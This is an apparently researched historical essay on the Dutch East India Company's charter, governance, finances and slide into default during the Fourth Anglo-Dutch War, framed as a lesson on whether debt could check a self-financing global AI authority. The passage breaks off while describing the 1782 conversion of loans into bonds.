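# The bankruptcy and nationalization of the Dutch East India Company, and what they imply for a self-financing global AI authority

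## What was the Dutch East India Company, and who could end it?

The Dutch East India Company was a chartered trading company, known as the VOC after the initials of its Dutch name, Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie. The States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, founded it in 1602 and gave it a monopoly of Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. It became the largest of the European companies trading with Asia. It also governed territory there, kept an army and, for almost two centuries, largely financed itself by selling Asian goods in Europe. Between 1795 and 1800 the Dutch state took it over and let its charter expire.

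The Dutch East India Company kept operating for fourteen years after it stopped paying its creditors on time. A body with its own soldiers, forts and income does not have to give up control when its creditors complain, so bankruptcy, the usual explanation for the company's end, does not fully explain it.

The case bears on proposals for a global AI authority, an international body with power to license, restrict or itself develop advanced AI. Such a body would be especially hard to remove if it were self-financing, meaning funded by its own income rather than by budgets that others approve. If debt alone ended the VOC, insolvency might act as a check on such an authority. If ending the VOC also took a war and a revolution, that check is much weaker.

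### The charter of 1602

Dutch merchants had sailed to Asia since 1595 in separate companies, most of which raised money for one expedition and repaid their investors when the ships came home. Competition between the companies drove down their profits. The Dutch Republic's leaders pushed them to merge, according to the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, a guide that the Dutch national archives published in 1992. The Republic was at war with the king of Spain and Portugal, and its leaders wanted one company strong enough to fight him in Asia. The merchants of Zeeland resisted until Prince Maurits, the stadtholder (the Republic's governor, from the House of Orange), intervened.

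The charter ran for 21 years. *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009) gives its terms in English. Nobody else could sail from the United Provinces east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan, on pain of losing ship and cargo. Article 35 let the company make agreements with princes and rulers there in the name of the States General, build forts, appoint governors, keep armed forces and install judges. *The Rise of the Company-State*, a commentary on the founding documents, traces the company's mixed character, "part company and part state", to this single article, which sits among clauses on business structure. The English East India Company's charter of 1600 contained no such explicit powers of war and diplomacy.

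The charter delegated these powers with conditions. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company. The company had to submit its appointments of governors and officers for ratification, and fleet commanders had to report in writing on each voyage. If the company's central board could not agree on an important matter, the States General decided it. The state, in turn, could not use the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without its consent.

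The States General also took a small financial interest in the company. It owed them 25,000 pounds of 40 groats each (about 25,000 guilders, or ƒ25,000) for the licence, and they invested the sum in the first ten-year account, sharing profit and risk with the other investors.

Koot concludes in *The VOC, the Dutch East India Company, 1602-1799* that the States General rarely interfered in practice. Distance alone would have made this supervision difficult, because an exchange of letters between Europe and Asia took at least a year and a half.

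### Six chambers, one board and a government in Batavia

The old companies survived inside the new one as six regional chambers, each with its own directors, shipyards, warehouses and books. The charter fixed each chamber's share of the business in advance, regardless of how much capital it raised. Zeeland had insisted on this because it feared that Amsterdam would otherwise take more than half.

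| Chamber | Share of the business | Directors | Seats on the central board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1/2 | 20 | 8 |
| Zeeland (in Middelburg) | 1/4 | 12 | 4 |
| Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn, Enkhuizen | 1/16 each | 7 each | 1 each |

The chambers other than Amsterdam took turns filling a seventeenth seat, so the board was called the Gentlemen Seventeen (Heeren XVII). It decided how many ships to send, how much silver they would carry, which goods to order and when to hold the auctions. It met for a few weeks two or three times a year, its membership kept changing, and its only staff was the company's advocate, who acted as secretary. The Nationaal Archief guide calls the central management badly constructed but adds that its decisions bound the chambers. Amsterdam prepared most thoroughly for the meetings and usually got its way.

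The charter left almost everything in Asia undecided. The company first put the admiral of each outgoing fleet in command, but this worked badly, so in 1609 it created the post of Governor-General and a Council of the Indies. In 1619, after heavy fighting, it founded Batavia, now Jakarta, on the site of the Javanese port of Jakatra. From there the Governor-General and Council supervised every other Dutch post from the Cape to Japan. They ran a high court and a central accounts office, and corresponded with Asian rulers and with the directors at home.

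Some of those posts were little more than trading houses that local rulers tolerated, while others were colonies. Vink, in *The East Indies*, estimates that about 290,000 people lived under the company on Ceylon in 1684 and about 70,000 on Ambon in 1689, and that its settlements held perhaps 66,000 slaves in the late seventeenth century. The company had taken much of this territory by force. Koot recounts that Governor-General Jan Pieterszoon Coen expelled or killed nearly the whole population of the Banda Islands, the source of nutmeg, and set up plantations worked by slaves. The company employed some 25,000 people at its Asian posts by 1750 and still had 18,500 there in 1780. Vink puts the military share at about half.

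### The shareholders' lost exit

Any resident of the Republic could invest in the company. Subscribers put in ƒ6,440,200, of which ƒ3,686,430, or 57 per cent, went to the Amsterdam Chamber, according to Gaastra's *The Amsterdam Capital Market and the Dutch East India Company*. That total never changed afterwards, although the business grew many times over.

The charter allowed investors to take their money out after ten years, when the directors were to open the books and invite new subscriptions. Shareholders could have closed the company in 1612 if enough of them had withdrawn, but the directors refused to repay the capital, and the States General backed them. From then on, an unhappy shareholder could only sell to somebody else, which took no money out of the company.

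Complaints won some concessions when the charter was up for renewal in 1622–23. Large shareholders could inspect the general accounts. After 1647 the directors presented these every four years, with a committee of the States General also present. Nine large shareholders could sit in on meetings of the Gentlemen Seventeen and make recommendations. Large shareholders also helped draw up the list of candidates when a director's seat fell vacant. In Amsterdam, where the most money was, few bothered to turn up. The same reform limited directors to three-year terms, but the company soon ignored this rule, and most directors stayed until they died.

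### Who held formal power over the company

The States General could legally end the VOC by letting its temporary charter expire. The company would then lose its monopoly and its powers of government at the same time. This was a stronger formal check than many public bodies face today.

The Dutch used the renewal of the charter mostly to bargain. Towns and provinces traded their support for favours, above all seats on the company's boards. In the 1642 renewal, Haarlem and Leiden each gained a directorship in the Amsterdam Chamber, and Dordrecht and Alkmaar also gained places. In wartime the States General asked for money or naval help. According to About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, a short web history, the company paid ƒ1.5 million in 1647 for an extension to 1672, though the figure deserves some caution. Doubts about the company's methods entered these negotiations only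 late in the eighteenth century, and even then, according to the Nationaal Archief guide, they did not amount to real criticism. Each round of bargaining gave more towns a reason to want the company to continue.

Public funding led more directly to supervision. After the States General subsidised the company in 1606, several provinces demanded a say in how it spent the money, and in 1613 and 1614 Gelderland, Utrecht, Friesland and the city of Dordrecht each gained the right to name a director. Something similar happened in the 1780s, when the company again needed the state's help. In the long period between, it needed little from the treasury, so outsiders had less to bargain with.

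Whoever chose the directors had day-to-day influence over the company. Under the charter, the provincial States were to choose each director from a list of three names. This rule never took effect in Holland, because a few days before the charter appeared, the States of Holland gave that choice to the burgomasters of each chamber city, at Amsterdam's suggestion. Zeeland's towns took over the same right in 1646. In 1749 the stadtholder William IV became the company's director-general and gained the final choice from the lists (Gaastra dates the change to 1748). He and his son William V took no direct interest in running the company and sent a representative instead.

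The burgomasters and many of the directors they appointed belonged to the regents, the patrician families who filled the town governments. Gaastra finds that five or six of Amsterdam's twenty directors were always sitting or former burgomasters, and that they formed the leading group on the board. They had first claim on the seats among the Gentlemen Seventeen, and one of them normally presided. In 1681 Joan Hudde, a director and the city's most influential burgomaster, proposed to his fellow directors that the company borrow from the city-owned Exchange Bank. In 1682 the burgomasters gave the bank standing permission to lend. The stadtholder also supervised the company through people from this circle. From 1766 to 1770 his representative was Thomas Hope, a leading Amsterdam banker who had already been a director of the company for ten years.

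The overlap had limits. In 1668 the burgomasters acted to keep too many members of the city government off the board, because they thought it bad for the company, and merchants and bankers continued to win seats throughout the eighteenth century. The board therefore still included people who understood trade, but the politicians who could end the company were not independent of it. Towns with seats on the company's boards also sent the delegates who voted in the provincial States. Letting the charter lapse would have required a decision by men whose relatives, colleagues and savings were in the company, and no earlier generation of them made it.

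### Four terms

In everyday speech, "bankruptcy" can mean several things, and the argument about the VOC depends on distinguishing them. Suppose a company has ƒ10 in cash and ƒ90 in ships and goods. It owes ƒ80, of which ƒ30 is due today.

The company cannot pay today's bill. This is *illiquidity*, an inability to pay debts as they fall due. Its assets are still worth ƒ20 more than its debts. A *moratorium*, official permission to suspend payments to creditors, may be all it needs, because it can pay everyone after the goods arrive and are auctioned.

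Now suppose an enemy captures ships and cargo worth ƒ50. The company has ƒ50 left against debts of ƒ80. It is *insolvent*, meaning its debts exceed its assets. Delaying payment will not close the ƒ30 gap unless the company earns enough profit in the meantime.

*Nationalization* is a state's takeover of a company's property and management, with or without its debts. If the state accepts the debts, taxpayers must cover the shortfall. If it takes the ƒ50 of property without the debts, the creditors lose even the ƒ50 they could have recovered.

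Historians do not always use the words this way. Gaastra writes that the moratorium of 1782 meant the loss of the company's "solvency", but he is describing its ability to pay and borrow, which is closer to liquidity.

### The last twenty years

Accounts differ on when the charter ended. Vink writes that it lapsed on 31 December 1799. The Nationaal Archief guide says the state revoked it on 1 January 1800, only a day later, but elsewhere gives 31 December 1800 as the end of the final extension.

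| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1780 | War breaks out with England. The company almost immediately has trouble repaying its short-term loans. |
| February 1782 | The company asks the States of Holland for a moratorium and receives it. New loans now require a state guarantee. |
| 1782–1783 | The return fleets, whose cargoes supply the company's cash, cannot reach Europe. |
| 1784 | The war ends. The company stays afloat only with government support. |
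| 1786 | Six additional directors join the Amsterdam Chamber to deal with Asian affairs. |
| 1790 | Holland and Zeeland set up a state committee to supervise the company. |
| 1793 | Two commissioners leave for Asia in a last attempt at reform. |
| 1795 | French troops invade, and the Batavian Republic replaces the old Dutch Republic. Most of the company's Asian posts fall into English hands. |
| 24 December 1795 | The States General decree the dismissal of the directors. |
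| 1 March 1796 | A state committee of twenty-one members takes over the management. The company's debts stand well above ƒ100 million. |
| 31 December 1799 or 1 January 1800 | The charter ends, on the most common dating. |
| 15 May 1800 | A Council for the Asiatic Possessions and Establishments succeeds the committee. |

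## How did the company finance itself, and how weak was it by 1780?

Most of the company's income came from two auctions a year in the Netherlands. It paid for ships and silver long before it could sell the goods from a voyage, and it borrowed to cover the wait. In 1780 its assets still exceeded its debts by a wide margin, but it was vulnerable to running out of cash because most of its debt was short-term and it could repay only if its ships kept returning.

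### One year's money

Each year the government in Batavia sent home a list of demands, including the silver and gold it thought the Asian posts would need. The Gentlemen Seventeen decided how much to grant and how many ships to send. Precious metal was the most valuable part of the outward cargo because Asian buyers wanted few European goods. Between 1700 and 1750 Batavia recorded receipts of ƒ228 million in metal and ƒ101 million in goods, according to Gaastra's *De Verenigde Oost-Indische Compagnie in de zeventiende en achttiende eeuw*, a study of the company's ships and cargoes. Much of the ƒ101 million was probably equipment for the company's own use. The chests of coin travelled in the skipper's cabin while the holds stayed half empty, but on the way home the crews filled every corner of the ship.

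The ships left in autumn, around Christmas and in spring. The *Introduction* to VOC Warfare, a website on the company's wars, explains that the directors added the autumn sailing because the Christmas ships often reached Batavia too late to catch the monsoon winds on which trade within Asia depended.

The return fleet normally reached the Netherlands between mid-August and the end of September. The directors were so anxious for news of the fleet that they paid ƒ50 to the fisherman who first reported it. They held the main auction in October or November, after the English company's sales in London had given them an idea of prices. They sold spices and pepper at a second auction in spring. Buyers paid through their accounts at Amsterdam's Exchange Bank, which also supplied most of the silver for the next ships.

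The averages for the 1770s show roughly how large the sums were. Gaastra supplies the shipping and cargo figures and calls those after 1750 provisional. The revenue and spending figures come from J.P. de Korte's study of the company's accounts, and Vink reproduces them in *The East Indies*.

| Item | Yearly average, 1770–80 |
|---|---|
| Ships leaving the Netherlands | 29 |
| Silver and gold on board | ƒ4.8 million |
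| Ships leaving Asia for home | about 25 |
| Purchase price of their cargoes in Asia | ƒ7.1 million |
| Auction revenue | ƒ20.0 million |
| Spending in the Netherlands | ƒ18.7 million |
| Remainder | ƒ1.3 million |

The company sold its goods for almost three times what it had paid in Asia, but it had little left after paying for shipbuilding, outfitting, and the money and goods it sent to Asia. De Korte's spending total for 1700–1795 matches the one the Nationaal Archief guide gives for exactly these items. The total excludes dividends, which had to come out of the remaining ƒ1.3 million.

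The long delay between spending and revenue made this thin margin harder to manage. Even sending a letter and getting a reply took a year and a half, so silver shipped one autumn could hardly come back as auction money before the autumn two years later. By then the company had already paid for more fleets.

The company also had to pay bills of exchange. An employee in Asia who wanted to send his savings home handed cash to the company there and received a bill, which the chambers paid in the Netherlands some months later. This gave the Asian posts money to trade with. In the eighteenth century these payments came to ƒ2–3 million in some years and fell due soon after the fleet arrived. From 1760 the directors spread them out, paying two-thirds after the autumn sale and one-third after the spring sale.

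### Shares, bonds and anticipation money

The company had three sources of outside funds. Gaastra gives their size and cost.

| Source | Amount | Cost | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share capital | ƒ6.44 million, never increased | In the eighteenth century, a dividend of at least 12½ per cent of face value every year until 1781 | None |
| Bonds | About ƒ7.6 million for most of the eighteenth century | Over 6 per cent in the seventeenth century, 2½ to 3 per cent in the eighteenth | When the company chose |
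| Anticipation money | Seldom above ƒ2 million before 1735; ƒ22 million in 1765; ƒ18 million around the outbreak of war | 4 to 5 per cent in the early 1680s, 2 to 2½ per cent in 1765 | In principle, after the auctions |

Shares and bonds were safe forms of funding for the company because their holders could not force it to find a large sum at short notice. Shareholders could not withdraw their money. Bonds originally ran for six months, later for a year and from 1666 for three years, but the company eventually issued bonds that it could redeem whenever it liked.

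Anticipation money was riskier. It consisted of short-term loans that merchants made before an auction, against its expected proceeds. In return they received priority at the sale and a higher interest rate if they bought something. Other investors also lent, and for a long time the Amsterdam directors gave themselves the first chance to do so. In 1681 the company was paying them 5 per cent, while Joan Hudde's plan was to borrow from the Exchange Bank at 4 per cent. The burgomasters capped the bank's lending to the company at ƒ1.7 million in 1682 and at ƒ3 million from 1698. By the time of the war the bank had lent ƒ5.1 million.

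After 1735 many lenders left their money in the company when the auctions ended. They could sell their receipts on the exchange if they needed cash, so they had little reason to ask for repayment. Loans meant to last a season became a permanent part of the company's funding. The arrangement still depended on the lenders' confidence.

Gaastra's rates suggest that these debts carried low interest in the eighteenth century, although *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz 2008), a Leiden thesis on the company's last half-century, describes the interest as high. At 2½ per cent, even the peak of ƒ22 million cost only ƒ550,000 a year, less than the smallest dividend of the period, about ƒ805,000. Because the company could afford the interest, it was probably easier to ignore the danger that lenders might one day refuse to renew the loans.

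The company could have raised more share capital, as the English and French companies did when they ran into trouble, but according to Nierstrasz the Dutch directors never considered it. They could also have asked the Republic to pay some of their military costs, though it might then have demanded a say in their policy. Nierstrasz finds that until 1784 the Republic neither sent warships or troops under its own command to help the company in Asia nor interfered with the company's authority there. Borrowing from private investors therefore helped to keep the government out. A body that finances itself this way depends on its lenders instead of the treasury, and one large lender to the company belonged to the city of Amsterdam.

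### Growth without more profit

For much of the seventeenth century, the Asian side of the business supported itself. The company bought cloth in India, exchanged it for spices in the Moluccas, and sold the spices all over Asia. After 1639 it was the only European trader in Japan, where it could buy silver cheaply. The Nationaal Archief guide reports that the company's Asian income exceeded its Asian spending between about 1635 and 1690. In the eighteenth century the Asian business made a loss year after year, and sales in Europe had to cover it.

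By Gaastra's count, the company shipped ƒ125 million in precious metal to Asia up to 1700 and received goods that had cost ƒ242 million there. In the following century it shipped ƒ448 million and received goods that had cost ƒ626 million. The value of goods received per guilder of metal sent thus fell from about ƒ1.94 to about ƒ1.40. This ratio is only a rough guide to performance, since European goods and bills of exchange also paid for part of the cargoes.

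Meanwhile the company grew. The economic historians Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude call this "profitless growth" in *The First Modern Economy* (1997).

| | 1630–70 | 1680–1730 |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly profit | ƒ2.1 million | ƒ2.0 million |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 18% | 10% |
| Yearly return on invested capital | about 6% | 3.4% |
| Share of profit paid as dividends | just under half | three-quarters |

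Invested capital here includes everything the company had put into the business, far more than the ƒ6.44 million that shareholders originally paid in. The figures imply that invested capital rose from about ƒ35 million to about ƒ59 million while yearly profit barely changed.

The reason was a change in what the company sold. Spices and pepper made up 57 per cent of the Amsterdam Chamber's sales in 1668–70 and 35 per cent in 1738–40. Textiles, tea and coffee largely took their place. The company had conquered the islands where cloves and nutmeg grew and could keep others out, but it bought cloth and tea in open markets against English and French competition. The tonnage of its returning ships rose by 125 per cent between the 1680s and the 1720s, but its sales revenue rose by only 78 per cent. Shipping more goods did not make each cargo much cheaper to carry, because the costs of crews, ships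 and administration grew along with the trade.

Cheap credit made it easy to continue. A return of 3.4 per cent was still slightly above the 2½ to 3 per cent the company paid on its bonds, but the margin was too small to absorb a bad decade.

### Dividends that the business did not earn

After 1730 the company paid out more than it earned in every decade except the 1760s, according to De Vries and Van der Woude. They estimate that by 1780 this had reduced its liquid funds in Europe by ƒ20 million and its capital in Asia by another ƒ4 million. The directors replaced the missing cash with anticipation money.

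De Korte's totals support this. In the 1750s auction revenue exceeded spending by a total of only ƒ3.1 million, while ten years of dividends at the minimum rate of 12½ per cent would have cost ƒ8 million. From 1730 to 1780 the surplus came to about ƒ50 million. If reserves also fell by ƒ20 million, and most of the money went to shareholders, dividends averaged roughly 22 per cent a year. Boxer (1979), in *On the eighteenth century as a category of Indonesian history*, likewise mentions annual dividends of more than 20 per cent.

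That rate applied to the face value of the shares, which sold for several times as much. At market prices the yield was about 2.9 per cent, hardly more than a state bond paid. Gaastra describes many large shareholders as families who treated their shares as inherited wealth and cared mainly about a steady income. A dividend cut would have hurt these families and lowered the share price, and many directors held large stakes themselves.

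The bookkeeping also made it hard to see how much the company could afford. The chambers recorded spending and sales in the Netherlands, Batavia kept its own books for Asia, and nobody combined them into one account of profit and loss. If the chambers sent ƒ5 million in silver to Batavia, the Dutch books recorded ƒ5 million spent, whether Batavia added ƒ1 million of it to its trading funds, which the company still owned, or spent that million on soldiers.

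Before 1730, the lack of combined accounts for Europe and Asia probably made the company look worse than it was. Dividends already exceeded the European surplus in most decades, but the directors were also building up trading capital in Asia, so combined accounts would probably have shown enough profit to cover the dividends. Later directors could point to the same pattern in the Dutch books even after the Asian capital had stopped growing.

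The two sets of books used different guilders. From 1658 the Asian offices kept accounts in "light money", which valued silver coins 25 per cent above their Dutch price, and the company changed the system several times in the eighteenth century. Records in Asia also differed from the stock in the warehouses. Yaemori points out in *Netherlands East India Company's accounting practices and its management* that the head office never adopted double-entry bookkeeping, although Dutch merchants knew the method well. Yaemori sees poor accounting as the main cause of the company's collapse.

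This goes too far. Better accounts would have shown the directors which parts of the business lost money, but they would not have made cloth cheaper or garrisons smaller. The directors could also see the most important warning without better accounts, because anticipation money, which grew more than tenfold between 1735 and 1765, was a debt of the chambers in the Netherlands. By about 1740 the directors knew that the business had to change, and they sent Gustaaf Willem van Imhoff to Asia as Governor-General with orders to reform it.

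### Was it corruption?

A Dutch joke reads the company's initials, VOC, as *Vergaan Onder Corruptie*, "perished under corruption". The company forbade most private trade by its employees and could punish it with death, but they still traded on a large scale, smuggled goods on company ships and used their posts to enrich themselves.

Boxer thinks this did serious harm. He cites research on Japan, where the private cargoes of the Dutch chiefs were sometimes worth more than the company's own, and reports similar abuses in Bengal. In 1759 the company sent an expedition to Bengal to resist the growing power of the English. The skipper Justus Baak had orders to stay in convoy but sailed ahead to get a better price for his contraband. His early arrival alerted the English, but nobody punished him. In 1791 an official committee complained that many employees were greedy and disloyal. Boxer accepts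 that these abuses were old, but argues that they increased in the eighteenth century and contributed powerfully to the company's decline.

The historian J.C. van Leur, whom Boxer was answering, had argued that such corruption did not necessarily make the administration less effective. The strongest evidence for his view is the English East India Company, which conquered Bengal even though its employees were also notoriously corrupt. Nierstrasz adds that recent studies of the Dutch company do not find that corruption was a relatively larger problem in the eighteenth century than in the seventeenth. If corruption stayed roughly constant, it cannot explain why the company stopped being profitable.

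Private trade also brought the company some benefits. The company paid low salaries because employees expected to make money on the side. Gaastra notes that much of the money they sent home through bills of exchange came from forbidden trade, which the directors knew. Until the bills came due, the Asian posts could use that money as working capital. One study that Nierstrasz cites concludes that the company would have collapsed earlier in Ceylon if it had not tolerated private trade.

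Nobody has a reliable figure for what corruption cost, so numbers probably won't settle this dispute. A more convincing criticism is that the Dutch company's rules turned its most enterprising employees into illegal competitors. It kept the trade between Asian ports for itself because it feared for its spice monopoly, while the English company left most of that trade to its employees and other private merchants and profited by taxing them. Boxer, following the historian Holden Furber, regards this difference as one reason why the English overtook the Dutch.

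### Other explanations of the decline

Losses in Asia account for more of the change. The trade that had paid for the company's posts there shrank as the states it depended on weakened or closed their markets. Japan restricted foreign trade from 1685, the Mughal Empire began to break up after 1707, and the Safavid dynasty in Persia fell in 1722. In India, competing European companies bid up the price of cloth, so people in the Spice Islands bought less of it and the Dutch found it harder to pay for spices.

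Military costs rose at the same time. The company fought to defend its position on Java and Ceylon, where it was becoming a territorial ruler. The French and English increasingly had the support of royal fleets in Asia. Van Leur thought weakness at sea was almost the only reason for the company's downfall. Boxer considers this too strong but agrees that naval weakness was a major cause. As early as 1744, Van Imhoff wrote that the company lacked good ships, men and officers.

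Other common explanations are weaker. The company sent most goods through Batavia, which was slow and costly for tea, while its rivals sailed directly from China to Europe. But the directors could address this problem, and in 1756 they reorganised the China trade on a proposal by Thomas Hope. Disease killed many employees, but it does not explain why the Dutch fell behind. Only about a quarter of the company's employees in Bengal ever returned to Europe, according to preliminary research that Boxer reports, but the figure for the English company's army there was almost the same.

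Sales in Europe held up well. The 1760s were the company's best decade ever for auction revenue, at ƒ213.6 million, and the 1770s were second, at ƒ199.6 million. However, rising costs in Asia and lower margins on the new goods had used up most of the profit. The losses had many causes, but they turned into short-term debt largely because the directors chose to keep paying high dividends without raising new capital.

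### The balance sheet of 1780

De Vries and Van der Woude put the company's net capital in 1780 at ƒ62 million, which implies debts of ƒ12 million given the assets they list. Gaastra reports ƒ18 million in anticipation money when the war began and about ƒ7.6 million in bonds, for a total of about ƒ25.6 million. The table applies both debt figures to the same assets.

| ƒ million | With debts as De Vries and Van der Woude imply | With debts as Gaastra reports |
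|---|---|---|
| Ships and goods in the Netherlands | 28 | 28 |
| Trading funds in Asia and goods on the way | 46 | 46 |
| Total assets | 74 | 74 |
| Debts | 12 | 25.6 |
| Net capital | 62 | 48.4 |

These two figures cannot both be counts of the same debts at the same moment, since the bonds and the Exchange Bank's ƒ5.1 million alone would exceed ƒ12 million. De Korte's decade totals do not resolve the difference, because they cover revenue and spending but not debt.

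The two figures may differ because they refer to different dates. De Vries and Van der Woude describe the company before the war, while Gaastra places his ƒ18 million between the declaration of war in December 1780 and the request for a moratorium in February 1782. The company may have borrowed more during those months to replace missing auction income. But Gaastra also writes that it had trouble repaying its loans almost as soon as the war began, and few investors would have lent another ƒ13.6 million to a company in that position.

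The lower figure could also be the debts minus cash in the Netherlands and money that auction buyers still owed, since the listed assets include neither. But a company with ƒ13.6 million in cash and payments due should have been able to repay its lenders for some time. Both effects may have contributed, but the difference remains unexplained.

The value of the Asian assets is uncertain too. If the ƒ46 million was still in light money at the original rate, it would be worth only about ƒ37 million in Dutch guilders. Even specialists have had difficulty with such conversions. *Feeling or Figures* (1984), a review of De Korte's book and of J.J. Steur's study of the reform plans, notes an apparent error in the dates Steur uses for these conversions. With the lower value for Asia and Gaastra's higher debts, the company's assets would still have exceeded its debts by about ƒ39 million.

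The company was solvent in 1780 on any of these estimates, but it could not have repaid its short-term lenders quickly. The ƒ18 million in anticipation money equalled almost eleven months of auction revenue. At the average surplus of the 1770s, the company would have needed nearly fourteen years to pay it off, even if it paid no dividends. Most of its wealth was in Asia or at sea, and the company could not use it to repay lenders in Amsterdam until a ship arrived and its cargo was sold.

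## How did the Fourth Anglo-Dutch War make it insolvent?

The war kept the return fleets from reaching Europe, so the company could no longer repay its short-term loans. It probably became insolvent more slowly, as it lost ships and posts to the British, had to borrow to cover its costs while it had little to sell, and came out of the war less likely to earn the money back. By 1790 its debts were larger than the value of everything it had owned before the war.

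### Why Britain attacked and the Dutch navy could not help

Britain declared war on 20 December 1780 because the Dutch were trading with its enemies, the American rebels and their French and Spanish allies. A 1674 treaty allowed neutral ships to carry any goods except contraband to both sides in a war, but the two countries disagreed about what counted as contraband (van Niekerk, 2015, *Of Naval Courts Martial and Prize Claims*). The Dutch included only weapons and other direct necessities of war. The British also included the timber, iron, sails and rope that their enemies needed for warships, and they searched Dutch merchant ships for these goods.

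The Dutch navy was in no condition to fight. It had only 33 warships available in Dutch harbours, 11 of them ships of the line, according to *'Zonder eigen gewinne en glorie'* (van der Dulm, 2012), a biography of the company's governor on Ceylon. Most were old and in very poor repair, and the navy had found only a small part of the 18,500 sailors it needed. The States General voted early in 1781 to add about forty ships of the line and frigates, but the work went slowly. The States General also wanted to send a fleet to Asia but could not.

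The Dutch navy had trouble even close to home. *Stadholderate of William V, continued, 1780-1788*, a chapter from a general history, describes how Rear-Admiral Zoutman took fifteen warships to escort 72 merchant ships to the Baltic in the summer of 1781. He met a British squadron at the Dogger Bank, and both sides suffered heavy losses. It was the only sea battle between the two navies in the war.

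In the years before the war, the company had needed little protection from other Europeans. *The Empire's Downfall (1780–1811)* (Knaap and den Heijer, 2025) notes that it was still the largest European colonial power in Asia in the 1770s, and that since the Seven Years' War it had stayed neutral in European conflicts and fought only Asian opponents. Now it faced Royal Navy squadrons, which the British government had placed at the English East India Company's disposal. With no Dutch fleet to defend it, the company's best hope was help from the French.

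### Ships, cargoes and posts

The best-known figures for Dutch losses cover all Dutch shipping, not just the company's. According to the International Institute of Social History in Amsterdam, the British had captured 200 merchant ships by the end of January 1781, costing the Dutch ƒ15 million. Van Niekerk puts the total for the whole war at 324 merchant ships, most of them small and most lost in the first three months. The ƒ15 million averages ƒ75,000 per ship, while a company ship returning from China could carry cargo worth almost nine times as much.

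The company's own losses came mainly after the war had reached Asia and the Cape.

| Date | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1781 | The British capture the *Held Woltemade* near the Cape, on its way to Ceylon | Not known |
| 8 July 1781 | The British seize 24 company vessels off Nagapattinam, on India's south-east coast | Not known |
| 21 July 1781 | Five homeward-bound ships lost in Saldanha Bay, north of the Cape | About ƒ3.4 million |
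| 12 November 1781 | The British take over the town of Nagapattinam, with its goods, 218 cannon and 3,000 muskets | Not known |
| 1782 | The return fleet stays in Batavia | Up to a year's sales delayed |
| 1783 | The company cancels its fleets | Up to a year's sales delayed |

The five ships in Saldanha Bay, four from China and one from Bengal, were waiting for an escort. The authorities at the Cape had moved them there to shelter from winter storms. Their captains had orders to burn the ships if they could not escape, but only one had prepared to do so, according to *Saldanha Bay incident*, a web history by the Cultural Heritage Agency of the Netherlands. Most of the crews were on land, and the sails were stored on two other vessels. Commodore George Johnstone had learned the ships' location from papers on the *Held Woltemade*. He sailed in under French flags and captured four of them. The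 fifth, the *Middelburg*, exploded.

The values the agency lists cast doubt on its claim that the company never fully recovered from this blow. They total about ƒ3.4 million, or two months of normal auction revenue. The agency does not say whether they are purchase prices or expected sale prices. They average almost ƒ680,000 per ship, while an average cargo in the 1770s cost about ƒ280,000 in Asia and sold for about ƒ800,000. Even at full auction prices, the five ships would have brought in perhaps a fifth of one year's sales.

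Nagapattinam fell partly because its governor prepared for an attack from the land and neglected the sea. Van der Dulm notes that after a warning of the war arrived from Ceylon, the governor did not order the ships in the harbour to move under the protection of the fort's guns. He then made an alliance with Haider Ali, the ruler of Mysore, who sent 2,100 men, but they could not save the town. In November, with one day's gunpowder left, the town's council decided to surrender.

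The French saved the Cape. Johnstone's main task had been to capture it, but Admiral de Suffren's squadron got there first, in June 1781.

Delayed and cancelled fleets did more financial damage than any single capture. The company sent its outward fleet of mid-1781 in secret and under naval escort. But because it feared British attacks, it kept the return fleet of 1782 in Batavia and cancelled the fleets of 1783. A few ships got through, including the *'t Loo*, which reached the Netherlands in November 1782 with cloth, pepper and coffee loaded in southern India.

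Other Dutch merchants recovered faster than the company. According to van Niekerk, they had brought Dutch shipping almost back to its pre-war volume by 1782, mainly by sailing under neutral flags. Using neutral flags was probably harder for the company because its ships were large, well known and bound for ports it governed.

### From missed payments to a moratorium

The company was having trouble repaying its loans before the war. *Death of a Reserve Currency* (Quinn and Roberds, 2014) uses the ledgers of Amsterdam's Exchange Bank to reconstruct the bank's accounts month by month. The accounts show that from 1775 to 1777 the company repaid every loan from the bank within four months. In 1779 it borrowed heavily and delayed some repayments for more than a year. In 1780 it again borrowed heavily and repaid none of that year's loans, although it sometimes paid interest. The war began only eleven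 days before the end of 1780, so it cannot explain the delays of 1779.

The war made this problem much worse. Around the time it began, the company owed ƒ18 million in anticipation money, including ƒ5.1 million to the bank. With the next cargoes in danger, private lenders would have struggled to sell their receipts on the exchange, so those who wanted cash had to ask the company for it. Gaastra writes that the company almost immediately failed to pay notes that fell due.

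Historians disagree about when the company officially stopped paying. According to Gaastra, it asked the States of Holland for a moratorium in February 1782. Quinn and Roberds, following Steur's study of the reform plans, write that the Amsterdam Chamber received permission to suspend payment on its anticipation money in February 1781. There may have been two decisions, one for Amsterdam, the largest chamber, and a later one for the whole company, or one of the dates could be wrong. The earlier date fits better with the company's inability to pay its notes in the first weeks of the war and with the bank's decision to stop lending to it in 1781.

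The moratorium gave the company time, but for two years it had almost no new goods to sell and had to rely on the stock left in its warehouses. It could not easily borrow either, because lenders now wanted a state guarantee and much better terms.

### Turning the loans into bonds

In 1782 the company offered to exchange its unpaid anticipation money for long-term bonds. The bonds paid 3 per cent interest, which the States of Holland guaranteed. Creditors who accepted gave up the right to be repaid after the next auction. The bonds held by the Exchange Bank ran for 33 years.

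To accept the offer, creditors had to lend the company another 50 per cent of what it already owed them. A merchant with ƒ10,000 in unpaid notes had to lend it another ƒ5,000. He then held ƒ15,000 in bonds, which were supposed to pay him ƒ450 a year. If he refused, he kept his original notes, which the company had stopped paying.

If every holder had accepted, the exchange would have raised ƒ9 million in cash and turned ƒ18 million of short-term debt into ƒ27 million of bonds. With the older bonds of about ƒ7.6 million, the company would have owed ƒ34.6 million. This is close to De Korte's figure of ƒ38 million, cited by Quinn and Roberds, for its total debt at the end of the war. The similarity suggests that the company's debts in 1780 were closer to the higher estimate of ƒ25.6 million than to ƒ12 million. If it had owed only ƒ12 million in 1780, it would have had to borrow ƒ26 million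 during the war, when few people would lend to it.

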